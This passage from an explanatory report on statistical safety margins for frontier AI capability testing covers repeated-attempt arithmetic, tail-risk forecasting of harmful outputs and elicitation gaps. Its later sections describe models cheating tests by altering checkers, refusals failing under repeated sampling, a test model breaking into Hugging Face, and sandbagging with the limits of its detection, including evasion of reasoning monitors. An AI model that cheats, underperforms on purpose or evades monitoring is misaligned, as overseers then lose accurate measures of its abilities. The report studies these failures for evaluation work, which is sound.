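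The treatment of outliers is easier to change. Zhang and colleagues argue that a real improvement spreads to many models, whereas an isolated spike may come from a model that trained on the test questions. This is reasonable for planning, but a safety margin has to cover even a single model with an unusual and genuine skill. Testers could give each outlier new questions of the same kind and keep it in the data if it still does well. Checking the whole population takes less work. Zhang and colleagues compared scores on a 2025 mathematics competition with scores on an older set of problems, and found no clear sign that models released after the competition did unexpectedly well on it (p = 0.15, from 90 models).

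A harder problem is that the boundary describes the models people happened to build and submit. In the last period, 17 base models account for about 1,100 variants, and two of them account for a third, so there are far fewer independent results than points. A leading laboratory also has more staff and data than the makers of these variants, and techniques that it doesn't publish. Its next model is not a random draw from the leaderboard, so its chance of exceeding the 98th percentile could be much more than 2%. Zhang and colleagues say that the true boundary could be higher if a strong family of models is underrepresented.

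An analyst could give more weight to leading developers, but few of them disclose their compute. When Zhang and colleagues fitted boundaries to closed frontier models, they found a clear relationship between compute and score on GPQA, but none on two mathematics benchmarks.

The largest gap in the evidence is how well the fitted curve holds for a model trained with more compute than any before it. To avoid extrapolation, the tests across time compared only the range of compute that both periods shared, and they covered only one period ahead. An analyst could measure the error from extrapolating by holding out the largest models, fitting the curve to the rest and counting how many of the held-out models exceed it, though this would cover only past increases in scale.

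The horizontal axis also leaves out the computation a model uses for each answer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that increasing this computation raised frontier models' scores on seven hard benchmarks, by amounts that varied greatly between benchmarks.

Cost is less of an obstacle. Zhang and colleagues' method chooses which models to evaluate based on their size and compute. It recovered nearly the same boundaries for about 20% of the cost, and 5% was enough on GPQA and MuSR. A safety institute could therefore afford to run a suite of dangerous-task proxies on many older models and fit a boundary for the task it cares about.

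### Fitting the record-holders

Other forecasters fit a curve only to the models that set records. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, counted a model as on the frontier if no earlier or smaller model had beaten its score. They compared six ways of predicting frontier scores, using 38 models and the same six benchmarks as Zhang and colleagues. Some methods predicted the score directly from release date or compute. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, such as a rating based on people's preferences between answers.

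The typical forecast error for later frontier models ranged from 8.2 to 19.7 percentage points, and release date usually predicted performance better than compute did. The method Pimpale and colleagues used for their forecasts had an error of 9.5 points. Each forecast is still a central estimate, though of the record score rather than the average model's score. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 98% upper limit is about 2.05 × 9.5 = 19 points above the forecast. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they forecast that the best-equipped systems would reach 66% in January 2026, so the upper limit would be about 85%.

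Even that is probably too low, because some of the test windows were as short as two months, while the forecast extended about a year ahead. Pimpale and colleagues add that they have few frontier models to fit and that most of these came before developers trained models to reason at length.

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, come closer to a bound on the next record. They studied 1,552 improvements on 435 machine learning benchmarks up to November 2021 and modelled how improvements shrink as records accumulate. About 2% of the improvements differed from the model's prediction by a factor of 7.4 or more, as the model implied.

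Improvements are measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A typical gain of 0.135 units would raise a record of 60% to about 63%. A gain 7.4 times as large would raise it to 80%, and the model gives a jump of at least that size a chance of about 2%. Such jumps are rare, but a safety margin of a few percentage points would be too small to cover one.

Erdil and Sevilla also tested whether records come from repeated draws from a fixed population. In that case, each wait for a new record would be about 2.7 times as long as the last. The actual waits stayed roughly constant or grew slowly, as one would expect if successive models tend to perform better. Several records can be set before an analyst next refits the curve, so the safety margin has to cover their combined gain.

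## Rare successes and repeated attempts

A benchmark score, even a record-holder's, is an average over many tasks, and the model usually gets only one attempt at each. People who want to misuse a model can keep trying. If a model completes a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails all n attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

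1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 63% over 100 independent attempts and 99.3% over 500. The same arithmetic applies to a model with many users. If it answers a million requests a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, it will give one harmful answer a day on average, and at least one on 63% of days.

### What an average leaves out

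Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and has an average success rate of 1%. The share it would solve with more attempts depends on how that 1% is spread over the tasks.

| How the 1% average arises | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has p = 1% | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| Ten tasks have p = 10%, the rest zero | 1% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
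| p varies smoothly, with many very hard tasks | 1% | 22% | 37% | 50% |

The last row assumes that p follows a beta distribution (a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1) with parameters 0.1 and 9.9. Testers who run each task once would expect one success in each of the three cases. With 20 attempts per task, they could start to tell the cases apart, because they would see successes on about 18 tasks in the first case and about 9 in the second.

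The second case is riskier if the dangerous task is among the ten, because an attacker would then have an even chance of succeeding within about seven attempts, compared with 69 in the first case.

Repeated attempts can make a real model much more likely to give at least one harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models that their developers had trained to refuse. With one answer per request, taking the most probable word at each step, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached 63.9%, a difference between the two models that the single-answer test did not show.

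These figures measure how often refusals fail, not how skilled the model is, although the same arithmetic applies to both. They may also be too high, because another model judged the answers and model judges make mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, then with 10,000 attempts per request it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one. Measuring rare successes requires a scorer whose error rate is much lower than the success rate.

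### What a clean test allows

Testers often find no successes at all, and it is tempting to read this as a success rate of zero. Suppose a model fails all 60 attempts at a task. The highest success rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the p for which 60 straight failures would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

If a model fails all 60 independent attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 4.9%. Wilks's rule for tolerance limits uses the same reasoning. The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n, which gives 5%. A model with a 4.9% success rate is practically certain to succeed at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. The 60 failures are therefore good evidence about whether one user will succeed in one attempt, but almost no evidence about whether a persistent attacker will eventually succeed.

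Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that attackers who make 1,000 attempts between them have at most a 2% chance of succeeding. The success rate per attempt, p, can then be at most about 1 in 50,000, and testers need about 148,000 attempts without a success to show this. The number of test attempts needed grows in proportion to the number of attacker attempts, at about 148 to 1.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, turned this reasoning into a ceiling on the confidence that a clean result can support. She compares two hypotheses, that the model is dangerous and gives harmful output at some rate p, or that it is acceptable and does so at half that rate. A clean result lowers the odds of the dangerous hypothesis by a factor that depends on p and n:

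[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

Kaur uses "evidential ceiling" to mean the largest shift that one result can produce within a fixed testing budget. With 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, a clean result at p = 1% multiplies the odds of the dangerous hypothesis by 0.07. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely would then give the dangerous one about a 7% chance. At p = 0.1% the factor is 0.77, and the same person would still give it about a 43% chance.

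| Harm rate if the model is dangerous | Chance that 520 prompts find nothing | Clean trials needed to cut the odds 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 915 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 921,028 |

The last column gives the standard for a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The eight test suites that Kaur reviewed have between 250 and 2,100 prompts, too few to meet this standard when the rate is 0.1% or lower. Even with 100,000 trials, a clean result cannot halve the odds that the model is dangerous if the rate is below about 1.4 × 10^-5, or 1 in 72,000. For dangers that rare, Kaur thinks developers should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

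The exact boundary depends only slightly on Kaur's choice of hypotheses. If she compared the dangerous model with one that never gives harmful output, instead of one half as bad, the boundary would fall only to about 1 in 144,000. She says the mathematics is elementary and the harm rates are assumptions, because developers publish few real ones. She also defends benchmarks against critics who call them worthless, since a few hundred clean trials are strong evidence against a harm rate of 1%.

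An inability argument claims more than a low harm rate, so one success that testers can reproduce refutes it, however many earlier trials failed.

Kaur's ceiling is much less restrictive for tests that discriminate well. Suppose a team of experts would elicit harm from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed campaign by that team gives as much evidence as roughly 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. These percentages are illustrative, and to justify real ones a developer has to try the procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur found that developers almost never report such results.

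### Measuring rates that ordinary tests miss

Testers can also estimate a small success rate without waiting for successes. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard method for rare events. They altered each model's internal activity to make it more willing to give harmful answers, sampled from the altered model, and weighted the answers to correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times more likely than the original to write a harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a success.

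With 500 samples, the method could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would have only a 5% chance of producing even one answer that rare in 500 tries. The method's estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's parameters, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial systems.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model gives extreme answers, using only the answers themselves. A program generates random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme answers, and searches among similar prompts for more extreme ones. If it keeps the top 10% each round, four rounds reach answers that about 1 random prompt in 10,000 would produce (0.1^4 = 0.0001). The researchers tested this on excessively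 long and repetitive answers, using as few as 200 queries per estimate, but not on dangerous skills.

Both methods estimate a rate for particular prompts, and the rate can change greatly with the wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, with no attempt to trick the model being tested. For one request, the chance that Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities apply to the prompt distribution they constructed and do not estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

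### From a small test to a large deployment

A developer may test a model on 1,000 requests and then receive a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to forecast what the larger number would bring. Their method has three steps:

1. They estimate each test request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. This is informative even when every sampled answer was harmless.
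2. They take the ten highest probabilities and convert each to a score, −log(−log p). For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls along a straight line in the upper tail.
3. They fit that line and extend it to the number of requests expected in deployment.

On the fitted line, the logarithm of the worst request's probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a probability of 1 in 10^6 and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10^4. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase, it reaches 2.67 for 10,000 requests, 1.78 for 100,000 and 1.19 for a million. The forecast worst case for a million requests is therefore about 1 in 15, although no request in the test had a probability above 1 in 10,000.

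Once the developer has the whole upper tail, the chance of at least one harmful answer across all the requests follows from the repeated-attempt formula, with a different p for each request:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This chance can be high even if no single request is likely to succeed.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, generating 100,000 requests for each. They mostly measured the probability that a model would write one particular sentence of instructions, which they could compute without sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, or 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about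 50, so some misses were very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten.

For a safety margin, the direction of the errors matters most. The extreme-value forecast was too low 34% of the time, and the bell-curve forecast 72% of the time. A cautious developer might accept an upper bound that is too low 2% of the time, so the extreme-value forecast is better described as a central estimate of the worst case that leans slightly high. A developer would need to add a margin to it. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make.

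The forecast also depends on only ten data points. If the highest probability among the 1,000 requests in the example had been 1 in 30,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for a million requests would fall from about 1 in 15 to about 1 in 70. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for billions of requests would cost too much. They also drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt and real users find new uses. The Yucca Mountain estimates went wrong by extending a curve into a range without data, which this method also does.

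*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes the model to make extreme-value forecasts of its risk more accurate. The training applies a correction only where it also lowers the risk, so that the model does not become more predictable by getting worse.

### Predicting success at k attempts

Pass@k is the share of tasks a model solves in at least one of k attempts. With N recorded attempts at a task, researchers can estimate pass@k directly as the chance that k of them, chosen at random, include a success. If one of 20 attempts succeeded, the estimate for k = 10 is 50%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) works out how much such estimates vary when the runs are independent. The direct method works only up to k = N, where the estimate for any one task must be either 0 or 100%. Estimating pass@k for larger k requires a model of how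 difficulty varies between tasks.

A puzzle in earlier results led researchers to such a model. On a single task, the chance that every attempt fails should shrink exponentially with k. Yet several teams had found that the average over a whole benchmark improved much more slowly, following a power law:

−log(average success rate) ≈ a·k^(−b)

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked both claims on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts. Each item did follow the exponential, and the power law in the average came from the hardest items. As the easier items are solved, more of those left have a tiny p, and if there are enough of them, the average changes slowly. In the last row of the table of 100 tasks, for example, the unsolved share falls from 78% to 63% to 50%, about a fifth less for each tenfold increase in attempts.

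Llama 3 8B was the exception on the harmful prompts. Its average success rate rose faster than any power law allows because attackers broke its refusals on every prompt within the sampling budget, so no prompts were nearly impossible and slowed the average. A developer who assumed a power law for such a model would underestimate the risk at large k.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore proposed estimating the distribution of p first and calculating pass@k from it. In tests on synthetic data, this recovered the exponent b with 100 to 10,000 times less compute than fitting a line to the averages.

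Several of the same researchers later found a fault in the method. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) showed that it consistently underestimates success at large k, because the way it bins success rates puts too many tasks near zero. The older line-fitting method was worse and often predicted success rates above 100%. It treats the estimates for different k as independent observations, although they all come from the same attempts.

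Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that p follows a beta distribution and choose the parameters that make the observed counts of successes most probable. They forecast by averaging the repeated-attempt formula over the fitted distribution. They also make each new attempt on a task with the fewest successes so far, because the hardest tasks determine pass@k at large k. In one artificial test with 64 tasks and only 256 total attempts, they predicted pass@1,000 with a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 17 for the earlier method. The test favoured their method because the true distribution was a beta distribution.

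The real data contained 10,000 recorded attempts per problem for mathematics, programming and harmful prompts. The beta-distribution method used a small part of this record to predict success at up to 1,000 attempts per problem, and its forecasts were the closest to the truth across models and datasets. The predictions can still be wrong, even with unlimited data, if the true spread of difficulty does not resemble a beta distribution. The method also treats every task as possible, so its forecast climbs towards 100% as the number of attempts grows, even if some tasks are beyond the model. This overestimates the danger, which is safer than underestimating it.

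The records could not show rates below about 1 in 10,000. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that frontier developers need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts than the researchers could check.

### One success or success every time

The repeated-attempt formula applies when one success is enough and the attacker can recognise it. It fits breaking into a server well, because a program can run each attempted exploit and check whether it works. For a biological procedure, an attacker may receive 100 answers, only one of them right, and have no easy way to tell which. If testing each answer takes weeks of laboratory work, only the few that the attacker can test count as attempts. Failures can also harm the attacker, for instance if the first failed intrusion alerts the defenders.

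Other tasks require success at every step. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step plan with probability 0.9^20, or 12%, but ten independent runs raise the chance of at least one complete success to 73%. If the model can check each step and retry it once, it gets each step right 99% of the time and finishes the plan in 82% of single runs.

For a given average success rate, variation in task difficulty lowers the share of tasks a model solves at least once but raises the share it solves every time. If a model has a 50% chance of success on every task, it solves 97% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 3% in all five. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, both figures are 50%. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) gives a formula for the share solved every time when the chance of success per attempt follows a mixture of beta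 distributions across tasks. This measure suits a customer who relies on the model, but a safety margin based on it would not account for attackers who need to succeed only once.

### When attempts are not independent

The formulas assume that attempts are independent and that each has the same p. Attackers can do better by learning from their failures. If the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one point with each attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 43%, compared with 10% for ten independent attempts at 1%. Kazdan and colleagues exclude such cases, including models that repair their code after an error message and attackers who revise a prompt after a refusal. Giving the model more computation within one attempt also changes p.

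Testers have the reverse problem, since dependence between prompts makes a test with no failures weaker evidence than it looks. Benchmark prompts often come in families built from one template, and a model that refuses one member will probably refuse the others. The correction for correlated training runs works here too. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to 520/(1 + 24 × 0.1), or about 153, independent prompts. This correction, which Kaur calls rough, raises the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures from 0.57% to about 1.9%.

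She gives an example from Anthropic's published evaluation of Claude 2. The company sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had drawn at least one harmful answer. This gives the rate per prompt, but users receive individual answers, and nobody can calculate the rate for the 1,640 answers from what Anthropic published. The five answers to a prompt were clearly not independent, since the model failed on about half its answers to one of the four prompts.

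In adaptive testing, an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person. The worst case is a model that detects the test and deliberately underperforms. Its failures then all result from one decision, so 100,000 failures may provide little more evidence about its ability than one.

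## Elicitation and the gap between measured and attainable performance

A test measures a model's performance with particular prompts, software and settings, and repeating it cannot show how the model would perform with better ones. Elicitation is the effort to get the best performance from a model, and the elicitation gap is the difference between measured performance and what better elicitation would reach. If a model scores 40 on a suite of proxy tasks and a skilled attacker could get it to score 55, the gap is 15 points. A safety margin that allows only for sampling error does not account for this gap.

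*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to estimate the gap. It reviewed techniques that improve a model after training, such as better prompting and tool use, and converted each gain into the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Most gains were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Developers now build many of these techniques into their models, so these figures are not estimates of today's gap.

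### Where the gap comes from

Prompting usually has a modest effect on an average score. *Structured Prompting Enables More Robust Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) compared the fixed prompts of HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks, with prompts optimised by a program. The fixed prompts understated performance by about 4% on average, and the optimised prompts changed the ranking of the models on three of seven benchmarks. Results on single requests can vary far more, as they did with the paraphrased requests to Phi-4.

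Agent software, or scaffolding, can greatly change a model's score. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from the paper's code and data. In late 2025, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 42% with their own agent software. The same model scored 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software. But METR reported in February 2026 that Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, gave no clear improvement over METR's own simpler software on its time-horizon tasks. The effect therefore depends on the tasks and on how good the original software was.

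*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates the effect of a worse scaffold using public comparisons on a programming benchmark. In that illustration, the worse scaffold leaves 53% of the performance, close to the 54% (42/78) on CORE-Bench. But the comparison also replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so part of the loss comes from the model. The CORE-Bench comparison isolates the effect of the scaffold better because the model stayed the same.

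Faulty tasks mostly lower scores, because a broken checker rejects correct work or a task has no solution. After Kapoor's team corrected the grading on CORE-Bench, the score rose from 78% to 95%. One checker had rejected 96.12 because the listed answer was 96.124991, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026). Some faults raise scores, such as a checker that accepts wrong answers.

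Impossible tasks account for a larger share of a model's failures as models improve. If 10 of 100 tasks are impossible and a model solves 45, the impossible tasks account for 10 of its 55 failures, or 18%. If a better model solves 85, they account for 10 of its 15 failures, or 67%. A tester who treats those 15 failures as evidence of the model's limits will be wrong about most of them.

Refusals also bias capability scores downwards, sometimes to zero, because a model that declines a task scores the same as one that cannot do it. The size of the bias depends on how firmly the model refuses. In tests by Angell and colleagues, many refusals that held on the first attempt failed after thousands more attempts.

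Fine-tuning can reveal skills that prompting misses. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, measured how small a change is enough. They trained only a few randomly chosen parameters of a pretrained model, kept the others fixed, and compared the result with that of full fine-tuning:

share of the gap recovered = (score after small change − score before) / (score after full fine-tuning − score before)

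If the model scores 40 before fine-tuning, 80 after full fine-tuning and 60 after the small change, the small change has recovered 50% of the gap. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about as much as two or three lines of text. That is too little to store much new knowledge, so the model must already have had most of the skill. The measurement helps to separate elicitation from teaching, although a better training run could score higher than full fine-tuning did.

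Several small shortfalls can compound into a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that a test that keeps 95% of a model's performance on each of nine choices, such as the prompt, the scaffold and the reasoning setting, keeps 63% overall. A test that keeps 90% on each keeps 39%. They warn that their calculation assumes the choices are independent, although extra computation can partly make up for poor agent software.

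Readers of published results often cannot tell how hard the testers tried. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models they audited disclosed whether reasoning was turned on. The median paper also tested a model about 10 points behind the best one available on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. That is 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The median shortfall was only 3.5 points in the 746 papers that gave a test date and a model with an index score, so the larger figure may partly reflect dates that the auditors had to estimate. A developer who catalogued other companies' results, as dam engineers did with storms, would still collect many figures that are too low.

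### Scoring a model that cheats

Cheating can raise or lower a measurement, depending on how the cheating runs are scored. A model cheats when it passes by exploiting the test itself, for example by finding the expected answer in a file or altering the program that checks its work. In June 2026 METR published three values for the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The value was 11.3 hours with cheating runs counted as failures, 71 hours under an intermediate treatment, and over 270 hours with cheating runs counted as successes. METR did not consider the figures robust.

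The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is about a year and a half of progress. Sampling error for a model this capable is also large, but smaller than this gap. When METR first published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, the 95% interval ran from 6 to 98 hours, a factor of 16.

More testing would narrow the sampling error but not the disagreement over scoring. Suppose a model makes 400 attempts at long tasks, with 160 honest successes, 80 successes by cheating and 160 failures. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the scorer leaves those runs out, and 60% if it counts as success. The sampling error on each figure is about 5 points either way. With 40,000 attempts in the same proportions, the error would shrink to about half a point, but the three rates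 would not change.

A 20-point difference in success rate becomes a large difference in time horizon because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. If each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.3, the difference between 40% and 60% equals 2.7 doublings, or a factor of 6.5 in time horizon.

How to count cheating runs when setting a safety margin depends on the threshold. If the threshold concerns cyberattacks, finding a hole in the test software is some evidence of the dangerous skill, so it shouldn't be counted as a failure. If the threshold concerns long engineering projects, a cheating run is weak evidence either way, because the model might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Counting every cheating run as a success is cautious, but it puts the time horizon so far beyond METR's longest tasks that the figure is hardly a measurement. Closing the loophole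 and rerunning the tasks is better, though a capable model may find another loophole.

### Testing with an advantage over later users

OpenAI acknowledges that its tests can miss part of a model's capability. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy it uses to decide which models need safeguards, treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on capabilities that may emerge in use and misuse, because scaffolding and elicitation techniques keep improving. OpenAI repeated the statement in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, written to meet Californian and European rules. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the whole point of such tests is to put an upper bound on capabilities.

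OpenAI was still applying the 2025 framework in September 2026. It had announced a revision in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and in late September it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was not monitoring the model because, by its chief scientist's account, it had underestimated what the model could do.

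The other case is Astra, which OpenAI was then preparing for release. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the company's highest cyber threshold. By 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold when it had the right tools and access. The first assessment was cautious enough for OpenAI to act on, even though the evidence was incomplete.

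Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a low estimate can still settle whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Every covered model goes through automated tests, with scores set in advance that indicate a possible crossing. If a model scores below them, the company's internal safety advisory group may conclude that it has not crossed the threshold and recommend no further action. The strength of that conclusion depends on how close the tests came to the best performance an attacker could get from the model.

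Testers try to close the gap by giving themselves advantages that later users will not have. OpenAI uses the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. It also plans to fine-tune a model if it will release the weights (the model's parameters), since anyone who downloads them can do the same. Testers who skip fine-tuning for a closed model assume that nobody will steal the weights and that the company will not later sell fine-tuning as a service. OpenAI treats selling fine-tuning as a change that can require a new assessment.

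The EU's code of practice requires its signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match the abilities of likely attackers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared what eight developers reported about their elicitation methods. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described several, including repeated attempts, tools and scaffolding, though OpenAI did not specify which tests of GPT-5 used its custom training, scaffolding and prompting. The institute found no mention of any method for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Those companies may have done the work without reporting it, but an outsider cannot assume that their scores are close to what an attacker could reach.

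The most thorough published attempt to measure what an attacker could get a model to do is OpenAI's study of its open-weight models, gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating a threat and gave it a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

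Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its High threshold in both fields. It might have raised biological capability slightly compared with other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss gives a more credible upper estimate than an ordinary test because few attackers have OpenAI's staff, computers and experience with reinforcement learning. But only one team tried, using 2025 techniques, and users can keep improving a model for years after its weights are public. The conclusion about gpt-oss also depends on o3 being below the threshold, so any gap in the testing of o3 affects it too. If o3's true capability was 10 points higher than OpenAI measured, a fine-tuned model 5 points below o3's measured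 score would be 15 points below o3's true capability, but OpenAI would not have shown that this higher capability was safe.

Expert teams can find what automated tests miss. OpenAI's framework provides for "deep dives", which include red-teaming by human experts, laboratory studies and assessments by outside evaluators. A specialist can notice that a model's wrong answer is nearly right and supply the missing hint, as a skilled attacker would. But a team of dozens working for a few weeks may miss what the model's many users find later. Kaur's check can be applied to these teams too, by testing whether they can elicit a skill from a model known to have it.

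Testers should distinguish methods that users already have from those they are likely to acquire. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that better scaffolding can make new safeguards necessary even when the model has not changed. Testers should therefore plan to retest models after release.

### A model that underperforms on purpose

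All these methods assume that the model is trying to do well. Deliberate underperformance on a test, called sandbagging, always biases a capability measurement downwards. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists sandbagging as a research category, to be addressed either by overcoming it through elicitation or by using a conservative upper bound on the results the model would get if it weren't sandbagging.

Deliberate underperformance can greatly lower a model's score in contrived conditions. Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, gave models an arithmetic test after letting them read a document suggesting that a high score would lead developers to remove their arithmetic skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 34%, compared with 99% when the document encouraged a high score. The experiment shows that a model can lower its score when it has a reason to,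 but nobody has a good estimate of how often current models do so in real evaluations.

Testers look for deliberate underperformance in several ways:

- They give the model the same tasks with and without signs that it is being tested or that its score has consequences. This can catch a model that reacts to those signs, but not one that holds back everywhere or recognises the test by other means.
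- They read the model's written reasoning for plans to do badly. This works only while the model writes such plans down.
- They look for odd patterns, such as failure on easy tasks and success on hard ones. A model that imitates a weaker model consistently leaves no such pattern.
- They train classifiers on the model's internal activity. These need examples of underperformance to learn from, and examples made in a laboratory may not resemble the real thing.
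- They fine-tune the model on correct answers, which can restore the hidden skill without first having to detect that it is hidden.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, compared methods for detecting deliberate underperformance. One team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Tests that looked only at answers failed when models imitated a weaker model. Classifiers that used the models' internal activity were more promising, but other behaviours that the first team had trained into the models could mislead these classifiers.

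Fine-tuning worked best, with a single correct demonstration of the task restoring full performance in the underperforming models. It sometimes raised the scores of honest models as well, so a jump after fine-tuning does not prove that a model was holding back. For a safety margin this matters little, because the higher score is the relevant one in both cases. The method is harder to use when testers have no correct answers to demonstrate, as with a dangerous task that has no close, safe proxy. A more capable model might also resist the training, which the planted models had no reason to do.

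The tests may become less reliable as the risk rises. The lowest tier of loss-of-control risk in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes, for example, a model that can subtly underperform when instructed to. A model in the next tier can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At that tier, a developer could no longer rely on most of the tests in the list.

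Outside evaluators are starting to get the access that stronger tests need. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that four organisations will receive checkpoints, training data and source code from OpenAI as each evaluation requires. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. Checkpoints are useful because evaluators can compare earlier and later copies of a model and investigate why a skill has disappeared. The assessments concern the models' conduct and OpenAI's safeguards, so they will not by themselves show how capable the models are.

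### Whether the gap can have a distribution

If the elicitation gap had a known distribution, a developer could add it to the margin in the same way as sampling error. For known methods this is possible in principle. Suppose testers gave 20 earlier models both a routine test and an intensive one with fine-tuning and expert help, and the intensive test raised the score by 8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4. If the gains follow a bell curve, the 95% prediction limit for the next model's gain is:

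8 + 1.729 × 4 × √1.05 = 15.1

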